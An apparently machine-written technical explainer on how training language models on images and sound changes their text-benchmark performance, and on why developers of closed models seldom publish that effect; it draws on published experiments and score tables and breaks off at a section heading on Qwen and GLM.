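# How developers of closed AI models report, or omit, the effect of multimodal training on text performance

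## What is missing when a multimodal model's text scores are reported?

A multimodal language model is trained on images, and often sound and video, as well as text. Most leading commercial models are multimodal, including OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Their developers routinely publish scores on text-only tests, such as exam questions in law or physics. They seldom publish how the same model would have scored if it had been trained without the other media, so outsiders cannot tell whether multimodal training improved its text performance, harmed it or had no effect.

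*NVLM* (Dai, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares its own models, built at the chipmaker NVIDIA, with the best ones available. Beside each model's text scores, it lists how much multimodal training changed them. For GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, closed models available only as online services, it reports scores but lists the change as "unknown".

### How developers train a language model

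Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer splits a very large, general collection of text into tokens (words or parts of words), the model predicts each next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when the prediction is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model is fluent and has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

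In supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of worked examples, each pairing a request with a good answer. *Controllable AI* (2026), a technical account of generative models, describes this stage as drawing out and formatting abilities the base model already has, more than adding new ones. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model produces its own answers, and the algorithm makes rewarded answers more likely. The reward can reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training".

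Multimodal training means training on images, sound or video as well as text, at any stage. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained its first Gemini models on all four together from the beginning. This is called early fusion, or native multimodal training. In late fusion, the developer takes a finished text model, the backbone, and trains it further with the other material. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes late fusion in a fully open Swiss project. The team resumed pretraining two existing text models on a mixture of text, images and audio, using about 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model, and included images again in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. After late fusion, the earlier text model is still available for comparison, but a developer that uses early fusion has no text-only version unless it trains one on purpose.

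### How images and sound enter the model

A language model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token of text and computes with these lists. Anything else a developer can convert into lists of the same length can go in the same sequence as text.

One way to do this is to turn pictures and sound into tokens. Xu and colleagues used an image tokenizer that replaces each block of 16 × 16 pixels with one code from a fixed set of 131,072. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a grid of 32 × 32 codes, or 1,024 tokens, about as many as 750 words of English. Their audio tokenizer produces 40 codes a second, so a minute of speech becomes 2,400 tokens. The model's vocabulary roughly doubled, from 131,072 entries to 266,440, and the embeddings of the new entries started out random. The team compares a picture in this form to a document in a language that is entirely new to the model.

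The other common method uses a vision encoder instead of codes. This separate neural network, usually trained on captioned images, computes a list of features for each patch of the image. A small network called a projector then converts the features into embeddings of the right size. Dai and colleagues calculate that a typical encoder turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into patches 14 pixels wide, into 16 × 16 = 256 image tokens. These tokens can join the text in a single sequence. Alternatively, the developer can insert extra "cross-attention" layers that give the language model access to the image features without adding them to the sequence. The developer can then leave the original weights unchanged.

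Developers of closed models have only partly disclosed how their models handle images and sound. For the first Gemini models, Google reported that sound entered as features from a separate speech model and that the models could produce images as discrete tokens.

### What the text benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Three text benchmarks appear repeatedly in announcements of new models.

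*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge and reasoning with 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 academic fields. Most questions have ten options, so random guessing gives a low score. Expert reviewers removed questions that needed a picture or a table.

GPQA Diamond is much smaller and covers science in more depth. It has 198 graduate-level questions that expert checkers answered correctly and at most one in three non-experts got right. One asks how far apart in energy two quantum states with given lifetimes must be to be distinguishable.

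The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. It has two papers a year, each with 15 problems and a three-hour limit, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The median contestant solves four to six problems. The testing company Vals AI left out the few diagrams when it gave the exam to models, because the text contained everything needed to solve the problems.

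All three have limits when used to detect a small change. The best models now score close to the maximum, and a model could lose some ability and still score near it. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results page lists a top score of 95.45% on September 1, 2026, or nine wrong answers out of 198. Its *AIME* page lists a top score of 98.13%, and the company has stopped running either test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the whole approach of using text-only, easily graded problems obsolete.

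Chance also affects scores, especially on short tests. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), a page in a collection of model tests hosted by the UK government, reports 76.7% for a small OpenAI model on that year's 30 problems, with a standard error of 7.9 percentage points. Vals AI ran each model eight times on its 60 problems to reduce random variation. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. Across 24 phrasings, Wang and colleagues saw them vary by about 2% on MMLU-Pro and by 4–5% on its predecessor, MMLU. Detecting an effect of a point or two therefore requires testing both models in exactly the same way, preferably on a long test.

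### The text effect

The text effect is the difference that multimodal training makes to a model's scores on text-only tests:

*text effect = score of the released model − score of its text-only counterpart*

The text-only counterpart is the model the developer would have had with the same recipe but without the images, sound and video. (Dai and colleagues used the backbone as a stand-in for it.)

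Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new multimodal model scores 88% on MMLU-Pro and that its text-only counterpart would have scored 91%. The effect of multimodal training on the text score is then −3 points. The 88% may still be the highest published score, and the developer may have reported it accurately. But without the counterpart's score, readers can't tell whether multimodal training lowered the model's text score, raised it or left it unchanged.

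Often the missing number does not exist because nobody trained a text-only counterpart, but some researchers do train one. For *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba pretrained a text-only model, a vision-only model and a fully multimodal model, all with the same number of parameters, and used the same text for the multimodal model as for the text-only one. The team did not repeat this at every model size because it was too expensive.

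Smaller experiments allow a more systematic design. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), every model was trained on 250 billion tokens of text and between zero and 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. The experiment covered six model sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports on a grid of models that combined five amounts of text with five amounts of multimodal data, from zero to 100 billion tokens of each.

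The phrase "same recipe" is ambiguous in all such work, because a text-only counterpart can be trained on the same text as the released model or with the same total computation, but generally not both.

### Differences between inputs are something else

Many published comparisons between text and other media test one model with two forms of input. They do not measure the effect of multimodal training on text performance, which requires comparing two models, one with that training and one without, on the same typed questions.

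Some of these studies test models on questions that come with images. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in the questions with pictures of what they stood for. Accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points with one replacement and by around 20 with more. When the study restored the full text and added blank white images of the same size, accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only result. So the presence of an image had almost no effect here, but the models had trouble when they needed information that only the image contained.

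Other studies test models on the same items in text and in another format. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) compares performance on the same conversations in text and audio. By its counts, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on about 86.1% of some 14,000 items from transcripts and 81.3% from audio. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares written questions with images of the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 1.6 points lower on the images, while GPT-5.2 scored 11.7 points lower.

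Researchers call this last kind of difference the modality gap, and it is easy to mistake for a loss in text performance caused by multimodal training. GPT-5.2's gap of 11.7 points means that it scored higher on typed questions than on questions shown as images. The test does not show whether its score on typed questions is higher or lower than a text-only counterpart's would be. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) describes a light round of fine-tuning that raised accuracy on text shown as images to the level of typed text or above it. A developer could close the gap in a closed model the same way, and outsiders would learn nothing more about how multimodal training affected its text performance.

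### Not measured, not published, or published selectively

An entry may be marked "unknown" for several reasons. The simplest is that the developer never measured the effect. Cost alone could explain this, since training a full-size counterpart for comparison would require a second pretraining run, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the resources for developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

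A developer may also have measured the effect and not published it. Companies withhold many technical results for commercial reasons, whether the results are good or bad. Google chose the data mixture for the first Gemini models by running ablations on smaller models. Ablations are experiments that remove or change one ingredient of training to see what it contributed. If one of the mixtures Google tested contained only text, the company had an estimate of how multimodal training affected text performance in models of that size. *Gemini* mentions the ablations in one sentence and gives no results.

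Selective reporting, in the strict sense, means publishing some results and withholding others depending on how they turned out. A developer would be doing this if it announced the effect of multimodal training on text performance whenever the effect was positive and withheld it whenever it was negative. Anyone who averaged the published figures would then get too favourable an answer. A developer that never measures the effect, or that keeps all such results private as a matter of policy, leaves outsiders uninformed but doesn't bias the published results.

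Withholding a score is not necessarily selective in this sense. The Gemini team decided not to report results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, after a search for leaked test data found problems. The team disclosed this decision in print and gave the leak, rather than the score, as its reason.

### Who needs the answer

Buyers who use a model only for text can choose between two models on sale without knowing how multimodal training affected text performance, because they can test both on their own documents. The effect matters to them when a supplier retires a text-only model in favour of a multimodal one and promises that they will lose nothing by switching.

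Researchers choosing a training recipe need this missing information more directly. Xu and colleagues made preserving text ability a primary constraint, but still had to decide how much of the training to give to other media. They chose roughly 40% for their smaller model and 45% for the larger. Developers of closed models may well have evidence on that trade-off from far larger models than a university consortium can afford to train.

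This also matters to anyone who reads rising scores as a sign of progress. A new version of a model often combines new image or sound abilities with more text data and better post-training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. Gains from those sources can outweigh a loss from multimodal training, so the text score can rise from one version to the next even when multimodal training has made text performance worse.

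## Why can training on images and sound change a model's text ability?

A language model uses the same weights for everything it does, so further training on one kind of material can raise or lower its performance on another. This happens even without images. *Uni-X* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-3B, a text model with 3 billion parameters, to a version trained further on computer code. The coding version solved 26.1% of a set of school maths problems, against 6.0% for the original, but scored lower on the general-knowledge test MMLU, at 60.8% against 65.0%.

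Training a model on images and sound can weaken or improve its text ability. It can overwrite text skills and use capacity and training that would otherwise have gone to text. Adding images and sound to a finished model usually means raising the learning rate again, which also does some damage. But some of what a model learns from images carries over to text, and developers often add better text data at the same time.

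### Overwriting text skills

Each training step adjusts the weights to suit only the current data. If a developer trains a finished text model only on captioned pictures, nothing corrects a change that helps the model predict captions but makes it worse at predicting ordinary prose. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability catastrophic forgetting.

In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) measured how training on images affects text ability in small models. They fixed the amounts of web text and captioned images, about 56 billion tokens in all, and varied when training on the captioned images began. Some models trained on a mixture from the start. Others trained on text alone for a while, then on a mixture with a higher share of captioned images, because the same amount had to fit into less training time. In the most extreme case, the model trained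 on all the text first and then only on captioned images.

The table gives the text loss at the end of training for models with about 300 million and 1 billion parameters. Loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

| Caption share once captions come in | Text loss, 300M model | Text loss, 1B model |
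|---|---|---|
| 45% (from the start) | 3.410 | 3.026 |
| 48% | 3.419 | 3.036 |
| 63% | 3.457 | 3.079 |
| 78% | 3.534 | 3.159 |
| 100% (all text first) | 6.314 | 5.854 |

Text performance collapsed in the last row, where the smaller model's typical probability for the correct next token fell from about 3.3% to 0.2%. In the other rows, training still included some text alongside the captions, and the damage was far smaller.

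Developers therefore usually keep text in the mixture to protect text ability, but it is not clear how much is enough. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, continued training an 8.3-billion-parameter text model on two mixtures of text, images and audio. The text loss stayed close to their prediction with 80% text, but spiked and did not settle with 20%. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier project that kept at least 70% text to avoid such harm. They also describe a study of a 3-billion-parameter model in which 10% text was too little, because text scores declined and never fully recovered with the largest amounts of image training.

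### Competition for the same weights

Keeping text in the training mixture doesn't remove all conflict, because learning from text and learning from images may require different changes to the same weights. The gradient is the list of changes, one per weight, that would reduce the loss on the current data fastest. If the gradients for text and images point in different directions, an update that improves the model's performance on one can worsen it on the other.

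Hao and colleagues measured the conflict between text and image–text gradients in a model early in its multimodal training. They computed the average gradient on text and the average gradient on image–text pairs, then took the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Even two samples of the same data give slightly different gradients, so the researchers also split the full data into random halves and measured the similarity between the halves' gradients as a baseline. They defined conflict as how far the similarity between the text and image–text gradients falls below this baseline.

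The conflict was greatest in the layers nearest the model's input and output, and weaker in the middle. Hao and colleagues attribute it to image codes being much harder to predict from the codes before them than words are in English, German or Chinese. The outer layers therefore have to handle two very different kinds of sequence, while the middle layers work with more abstract content that images and text can share.

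They then built a model with separate outer layers for images. In one comparison, increasing the number of image-only layers from 8 to 20 raised the MMLU score from 48.2% to 50.1%, although the number of text-only layers stayed at 14. They suggest that the score rose because the shared layers had less low-level image processing to do. A two-point difference in one small model is only weak evidence for that explanation.

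There is also some evidence against using gradient conflict as a warning sign. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model 63 times to answer questions about coloured grids and to produce such grids from descriptions. Conflict early in training was at best a weak predictor of how well the model ended up doing both tasks, and suppressing the conflict did not improve the balance between them. The experiment didn't test text ability, and a model this small may behave differently from a large one. Still, high conflict alone doesn't show that text performance will suffer.

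Audio seems to interfere with text much less than images do. In 268 experiments, Khandelwal and colleagues found that text and images interfered with each other, while audio had a negligible effect on both. They used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of the parameters and so partly separate the media. Audio may do more harm in a model without that design.

### Less room for text

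A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to train on less text to make room for images. Liew and colleagues estimated that, in their models, a token of image–caption data improved the basic learning curve for text as much as 0.438 tokens of text. For web documents with pictures among the paragraphs, the figure was 0.765.

Suppose a developer has a training budget of 100 billion tokens and uses caption data for half of them. The model then gets the equivalent of 50 + 0.438 × 50 = 71.9 billion tokens of text, before counting any harm from competition. If the developer instead keeps all 100 billion tokens of text and adds 100 billion of captions, the total is equivalent to 143.8 billion tokens of text, but the training run is twice as long.

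### Raising the learning rate on a finished model

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. Many developers keep it high for most of pretraining, then lower it in a final phase called the cooldown, when the loss falls sharply.

Late fusion often starts from a model that has already been through its cooldown. The model would learn unfamiliar image tokens slowly at the low final learning rate, so the developer raises the rate again. The larger updates disturb the weights that the cooldown had settled, and text performance suffers until the next cooldown. Xu and colleagues report that the makers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, also saw text loss rise when they introduced images, and left their learning-rate schedule unchanged for that reason.

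A text-only counterpart trained on the same schedule should show much of this loss in text ability too, because the images themselves do not cause it. Comparing a half-trained multimodal model with a finished text model will therefore tend to exaggerate the harm from multimodal training.

### How text performance can improve

The exchange rates of Liew and colleagues are above zero, which means that caption data taught their models something useful for text, as expected given that captions are text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports from controlled experiments that when different media help each other depends largely on how complex the data are. Models also benefited from sharing the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, while keeping separate feed-forward layers, which process each token individually. Training on all the media together from an early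 stage worked better than adding images late.

A text score can also rise because the developer improved the text data during multimodal training. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned their multimodal models, they added carefully selected text examples and used OpenAI models to improve the answers. They also included many maths problems with pictures, such as geometry questions. The models then did better on text-only maths than the text model they were built from, and Dai and colleagues credit both additions.

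Other teams had also mixed in text and still lost text performance, which Dai and colleagues attribute to lower-quality data. They may be right, but then the gain could come from better text data rather than from the images. To measure what the images contributed, one would need to compare the model against the original model fine-tuned on the new text alone.

Apertus 1.5 beats its predecessor on nearly every benchmark, but here too the gains may not come from adding images and audio, because Xu and colleagues also changed the text data. Maths and code made up about 41% of the text in the cooldown, compared with 15% in the earlier stages.

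### Freezing the backbone

A developer that adds image input through cross-attention layers can prevent any loss of text ability by training only those layers and freezing the backbone. Each new layer has a gate that controls how much it adds to the computation. When a prompt contains no image, the gates close and the model performs exactly the same calculation as the original text model, so its text performance neither drops nor improves.

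The drawback is weaker vision. Dai and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model of this type twice, once with the backbone frozen during fine-tuning and once with it free to change:

| Test | Backbone frozen | Backbone trained |
|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | 722 | 828 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 76.2 | 82.9 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 76.4 | 82.9 |
| MathVista (maths with pictures) | 60.6 | 64.6 |
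| VQAv2 (everyday photographs) | 85.3 | 85.2 |

Freezing the backbone did not affect performance on everyday photographs but made the model much worse at reading text in images. A 34-billion-parameter version with a trainable backbone scored 802 on OCRBench, well above the frozen model twice its size.

The extra layers also make the model bigger. Dai and colleagues note that such layers added 100 billion parameters to Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Freezing the text model works poorly in the simpler design that feeds image tokens straight into the text sequence, because it leaves only a small projector to train. With early fusion, there is no finished text model to freeze.

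### A formula for the effect on text loss

Liew and colleagues combined several of these mechanisms in a scaling law, a formula fitted to many small training runs and used to predict others. For text, it has this form:

*text loss = base curve + shift*

The base curve describes ordinary learning, with the loss falling as the model sees more data. It counts each token of caption data as 0.438 of a text token, so it covers the displacement of text. The shift is the extra loss from competition. It builds up after the captions come in and levels off at

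*B*₀ · *kR* / (*kR* + 1 − *R*)

Here *R* is the multimodal share of the training data after that point. *B*₀ is the size the shift would reach if that data contained no text, and *k* is the influence of a multimodal token relative to a text token.

Liew and colleagues borrowed the fraction from chemistry. They picture the model's capacity as a large number of sites, each suited either to text or to multimodal data. Multimodal tokens convert text sites at a rate proportional to *kR*, and text tokens convert them back at a rate proportional to 1 − *R*. The two flows balance when multimodal sites make up *kR* / (*kR* + 1 − *R*) of the total. They present this as a toy model to motivate the formula and do not claim that such sites exist.

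For caption data, they found *B*₀ = 0.741 and *k* = 0.105, so a text token pulls almost ten times as hard as a multimodal one. The shift is therefore small until captions dominate:

| Multimodal share *R* | Shift once it has levelled off | Fall in the typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.009 nats | 1% |
| 50% | 0.07 nats | 7% |
| 80% | 0.22 nats | 20% |

Documents that mix text and pictures do less harm. At a share of 50%, the corresponding fit gives a shift of about 0.03 nats.

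The formula can also estimate the text loss of the missing text-only counterpart. For the 300-million-parameter model trained on 45% captions from the start, the formula gives a text loss of 3.411, close to the measured 3.410. For a counterpart trained on the same total number of tokens, all of them text, it gives 3.337, so by this estimate multimodal training raised the loss by 0.074 nats. For a counterpart trained on the same text and no captions, it gives 3.379, so the estimated increase is only 0.032 nats. The estimated harm is more than twice as large when the counterpart has the same total number of tokens as when it has the same text.

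Applying these numbers to a commercial model would be risky. The largest model in the study had 3.5 billion parameters, and most of the fitting used the 300-million-parameter size. The fit for text covers multimodal shares only up to 82%, and above that the formula is inaccurate. For the small model that ended its training on captions alone, it gives a loss of about 4.0, but the actual loss was 6.3. Liew and colleagues also warn that the constants depend on the data and on how the model represents images.

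The main formula also assumes a constant learning rate. When the researchers extended it to include a cooldown, they found that lowering the rate recovers a substantial part of the text loss caused by a high caption share. Early fusion was still better for text than late fusion, but by a smaller margin.

### What happened during Apertus 1.5

Xu and colleagues give an unusually frank account of these problems in a large project. They continued pretraining their smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, in three main stages, then extended it to handle longer documents. In Stage 1, the model learned to predict text, image and audio tokens, using text, images and audio that were unrelated to one another. In Stage 2, it also received images with captions and speech with transcripts, but had to predict only the text. Stage 3 was a cooldown on higher-quality data.

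The team discarded its first attempt at Stage 1. It had used twice the original model's peak learning rate because the higher value had worked better in small experiments, but that advantage disappeared in the real run. The training data also lacked the high-quality English web pages, maths and code, because team members had stored parts of the collection in their personal directories, nobody had a complete list, and the launch scripts found only some of it. The model's text ability deteriorated. Its text loss eventually recovered but its benchmark scores did not, so the recovery in loss did not mean that the model had kept its text ability.

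For the second attempt, the team restored the original peak learning rate and the missing data, and kept the share of text at about 41%. Scores on general text tests fell by about two points, which the team accepted as a trade-off for adding images and sound. The scores recovered by Stage 2, but by then the share of text had risen to 66% and the model no longer had to predict image and audio tokens. Either change may have helped, so the recovery doesn't show that the loss would have disappeared under the Stage 1 recipe.

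The team also investigated why text loss gradually rose during Stage 1. Returning to the lower learning rate reduced the rise but did not remove it. Weight decay, a setting that keeps weights from growing too large, was not the cause. Freezing everything except the embeddings at the start only delayed the rise. Loss rose when the data contained plenty of both text and other media, but not when nearly all of it was one or the other. Xu and colleagues see this as consistent with the gradient conflict that Hao and colleagues described.

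They nevertheless conclude that the main cause was the learning-rate schedule. The original model had finished its cooldown, and raising the rate again hurt text performance until the next cooldown, when text loss fell sharply. The timing fits this explanation, but the result on mixtures is hard to reconcile with it. If the schedule caused most of the harm, text loss should also have risen gradually when nearly all the data was text. Perhaps the higher rate does the most harm when it amplifies conflicting gradients.

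The rise in text loss was easy to miss because the overall loss in Stage 1, averaged across text, image and audio tokens, stayed stable. Only a separate curve for text showed the rise. The overall loss dropped at the start of Stage 2, but only because it no longer included images and sound.

Another fault exaggerated the apparent decline in text ability. To run the benchmarks, the team converted its saved models to a different file format, and the conversion silently dropped a setting that the model uses to track the order of tokens, which lowered the scores. Even a developer with full access to its own model can overestimate or underestimate how multimodal training affects text ability.

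### Do larger models lose less?

In Stage 1, text loss rose far less for the larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters, than for the smaller one. Xu and colleagues infer that a larger model loses less text ability when new media are added because it has more capacity to absorb them. If so, the leading closed models, which are probably larger still, might lose very little.

Liew and colleagues found no such benefit. When they let the shift vary with model size, it shrank quickly for captions but hardly at all for text. The fitted exponent for text was 0.02, so a model 20 times larger would have a shift only about 6% smaller. They treat the text penalty as independent of size. This is consistent with their measurements in the first table, where raising the caption share from 45% to 78% increased text loss by 0.125 nats in the smaller model and 0.133 in the larger one.

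The Apertus comparison is weak evidence against this because the two models were trained differently. In Stage 1, text made up 74.8% of the data for the 70B model but only 40.7% for the 8B. Without adjusting for model size, Liew and colleagues' formula gives a shift of about 0.025 nats for the 70B model's mixture and 0.098 for the 8B's. The formula's constants come from different data and shouldn't be taken literally for Apertus, but the mixture alone could easily produce a fourfold difference.

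The 8B model's peak learning rate was also more than five times the 70B's. A lower rate changes a model less, so the model also forgets less. Xu and colleagues say the 70B's rate was probably too low for it to adapt well to images and sound, and the 70B did little better than the 8B on tests of either.

One detail does favour the capacity explanation. In Stage 2, text made up only 50% of the 70B model's training data, against 66% for the other model, yet the 70B model's text scores did not decline. But its learning rate was still low, and by then neither model had to predict images or sound.

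Khandelwal and colleagues don't settle the matter either. Their scaling law includes a penalty for sharing capacity, but this penalty shrinks as the model grows only because of the equation they chose. The law also includes a second kind of interference, in which images reduce the effective amount of text data, and the size of this reduction doesn't depend on the size of the model.

Both findings could also be partly right. Liew and colleagues' main result applies before the cooldown, the phase when the learning rate is lowered. When they extend their analysis to the cooldown, text loss recovers more in larger models, so a larger model could finish with a smaller penalty than a smaller model even if their penalties were equal before the cooldown. This would not explain the gap between the Apertus models in Stage 1, when neither had reached its cooldown.

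The same rise in loss can come with different drops in test scores. Between caption shares of 45% and 78%, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, fell by 1.0 point in the 300-million-parameter model and 2.9 points in the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy was closer to chance, so it had less room to fall.

On this evidence, a closed model's large size is not enough reason to assume that it kept its text ability. A proper test would require training models of several sizes on the same mixture, with a suitable learning rate for each, and comparing them with text-only counterparts after the cooldown.

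## How large is the effect where developers publish both scores?

When developers publish text scores for both a multimodal model and a closely related text model, the average difference in recent cases is usually two points or less. Losses of six or seven points were common in 2024, and a model can still lose five points or more in a single skill, such as contest maths.

The table lists such pairs of scores. The 2024 results come from Dai and colleagues. The later ones come from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) and *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, *Kimi K2.5* (2026) from the Chinese company Moonshot, and *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) from Z.ai and Tsinghua University. A plus sign means the multimodal model scored higher. For the later models, the average is the simple mean of the differences between published scores.

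| Multimodal model | Compared with | Text scores | Average change | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILA-1.5 40B | Its backbone | 4 | −6.9 | −11.1 to −2.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | Its backbone | 4 | −6.3 | −11.6 to −1.2 |
| InternVL-2-Llama3-76B | Its backbone | 4 | −6.7 | −10.4 to −3.5 |
| Llama 3-V 70B and 405B | Their backbones, frozen in training | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| NVLM-D 72B | Its backbone, before new text and image data | 4 | +4.3 | −0.3 to +13.4 |
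| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Its backbone, before new text, image and audio training | 8 | −0.9 | −7.0 to +5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | A text-only model of the same size | 17 | −0.8 | −5.1 to +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | A text-only model of the same size | 21 | −1.7 | −6.5 to +4.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B Instruct | A text-only model of the same size | 2 | −1.8 | −2.7 to −0.8 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | Its language-only base model | 8 | +1.4 | −3.0 to +6.7 |
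| Kimi K2.5 | Itself, before reinforcement learning on images | 3 | +2.0 | +1.7 to +2.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier text model | 7 | +3.7 | +1.6 to +7.6 |

Only the zeros for Llama 3-V isolate the effect of multimodal training on text performance, and they were guaranteed because Meta froze the language model's weights during that training. In every other row, the two models may also differ in their text data, post-training or total amount of training.

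### The 2024 models

Dai and colleagues averaged four tests: MMLU, GSM8K (school maths), MATH (harder competition problems) and HumanEval (writing short programs). The three models with large average losses kept most of their knowledge, losing between 1.7 and 3.5 points on MMLU. They lost far more elsewhere. LLaVA-OneVision, for example, fell by 10.5 points on MATH and 11.6 on HumanEval. (The −6.7 for InternVL-2 is the published average, but the individual scores imply −7.1.)

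NVIDIA's NVLM-D gained 4.3 points on average, mostly because its MATH score rose from 59.7 to 73.1. Its average gain on the other three tests was only 1.3 points, and its MMLU score fell by 0.3. NVIDIA also trained two other designs on the same data. Both gained more than ten points on MATH but lost about 0.3 points on average on the other three tests.

The 4.3-point gain partly reflects text examples that NVIDIA added during fine-tuning, so it can't be attributed to multimodal training alone. Those examples included three collections of maths problems and three of programming tasks, and maths and programming are the skills that improved. The image data also contained typed maths problems converted into images, which could teach a model maths without teaching it anything that depends on seeing.

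LLaVA-OneVision and NVLM-D share the same backbone, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, but ended up 24 points apart on MATH. Both had multimodal training, so the difference must come from how their developers trained them.

### Nemotron 3 Nano Omni

NVIDIA's 2026 model adds images, video and sound to a text model with 30 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned it in seven stages on about 467 billion tokens, then applied several rounds of reinforcement learning, some on text alone. One aim was to maintain the original model's text scores.

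| Test | Backbone | Omni model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest maths) | 89.1 | 82.1 | −7.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.3 | 63.2 | −5.1 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 33.3 | 32.0 | −1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 78.3 | 77.3 | −1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.0 | 72.2 | −0.8 |
| TauBench V2 (telecom customer service) | 42.2 | 42.7 | +0.5 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 71.5 | 74.2 | +2.7 |
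| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 35.9 | 41.0 | +5.1 |

The average change is only −0.9 because gains in following instructions and handling long documents offset much of the model's losses of 7 points in contest maths and 5 in programming. Without those two gains, the average would be −2.5. On AIME, the share of wrong answers rose from 10.9% to 17.9%, an increase of almost two-thirds. The average therefore understates the loss for someone who uses the model for maths or code.

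Chance could account for some of the smaller changes. The team averaged eight runs on AIME and four on GPQA Diamond, but ran LiveCodeBench, SciCode, IFBench and TauBench only once. Noise is unlikely to explain the AIME loss, which equals about two of the 30 problems per run, averaged over eight runs.

It is less clear what caused the gains. The text-only reinforcement learning reused material from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and the newer Nemotron 3 Super, which may have improved instruction following without images. The last fine-tuning stage taught the model to handle up to 262,144 tokens at once, and about 91% of its training tokens came from visual documents, so the better AA-LCR score might partly come from multimodal training. If most of the gains came from the extra text training, the effect of multimodal training on text performance is worse than −0.9.

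### Kimi K2.5

Moonshot tested when to introduce images during pretraining. In *Kimi K2.5*, the team compares three schedules with the same total amounts of text and image data:

| Images introduced after | Image share from then on | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 10% | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| 50% of training | 20% | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| 80% of training | 50% | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

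Starting early with a small share of images gave the best text knowledge score, 2.4 points higher than starting late. The other differences were below one point. This fits the evidence from smaller models that late, concentrated image training harms text ability more.

The experiment can't show whether training on images helped or harmed text performance, because the team reports no model trained on text alone. The total amount of image data was also the same for all three models. Images made up 10% of the data throughout training for one model, 20% during the second half for another, and 50% during the last fifth for the third, which each come to 10% of the total.

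In its other experiment, Moonshot took a model pretrained on text and images, fine-tuned it on text examples, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to visual tasks. These included counting objects, reading charts and solving science problems that required a picture. Text scores rose from 84.7 to 86.4 on MMLU-Pro, from 84.3 to 86.4 on GPQA Diamond and from 56.7 to 58.9 on LongBench v2, a test with long documents.

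The GPQA Diamond gain is about four questions and could be luck, but the MMLU-Pro gain is about 200 questions and is unlikely to be. The team suggests that visual training made the model better calibrated on text questions that resemble counting or reading text in images.

But the team reports no comparison model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on text problems. Text problems might have raised the scores as much or more, since practice at solving hard problems may improve reasoning whether or not the problems contain pictures. The result does show that a round of purely visual training need not harm text performance. It doesn't measure the effect of the earlier pretraining on images, because both the "before" and "after" models had already received it.

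Kimi K2.5 also beat Kimi K2 Thinking on all seven text tests that Moonshot lists for both. The gains ranged from 1.6 points on AIME 2025 to 7.6 on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. But K2 Thinking is an especially weak stand-in for a text-only counterpart to K2.5. Moonshot pretrained the original K2 on 15 trillion tokens, then trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion more, with extra weight on code. A text model given that much further training would probably have improved too.

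### Qwen and GLM

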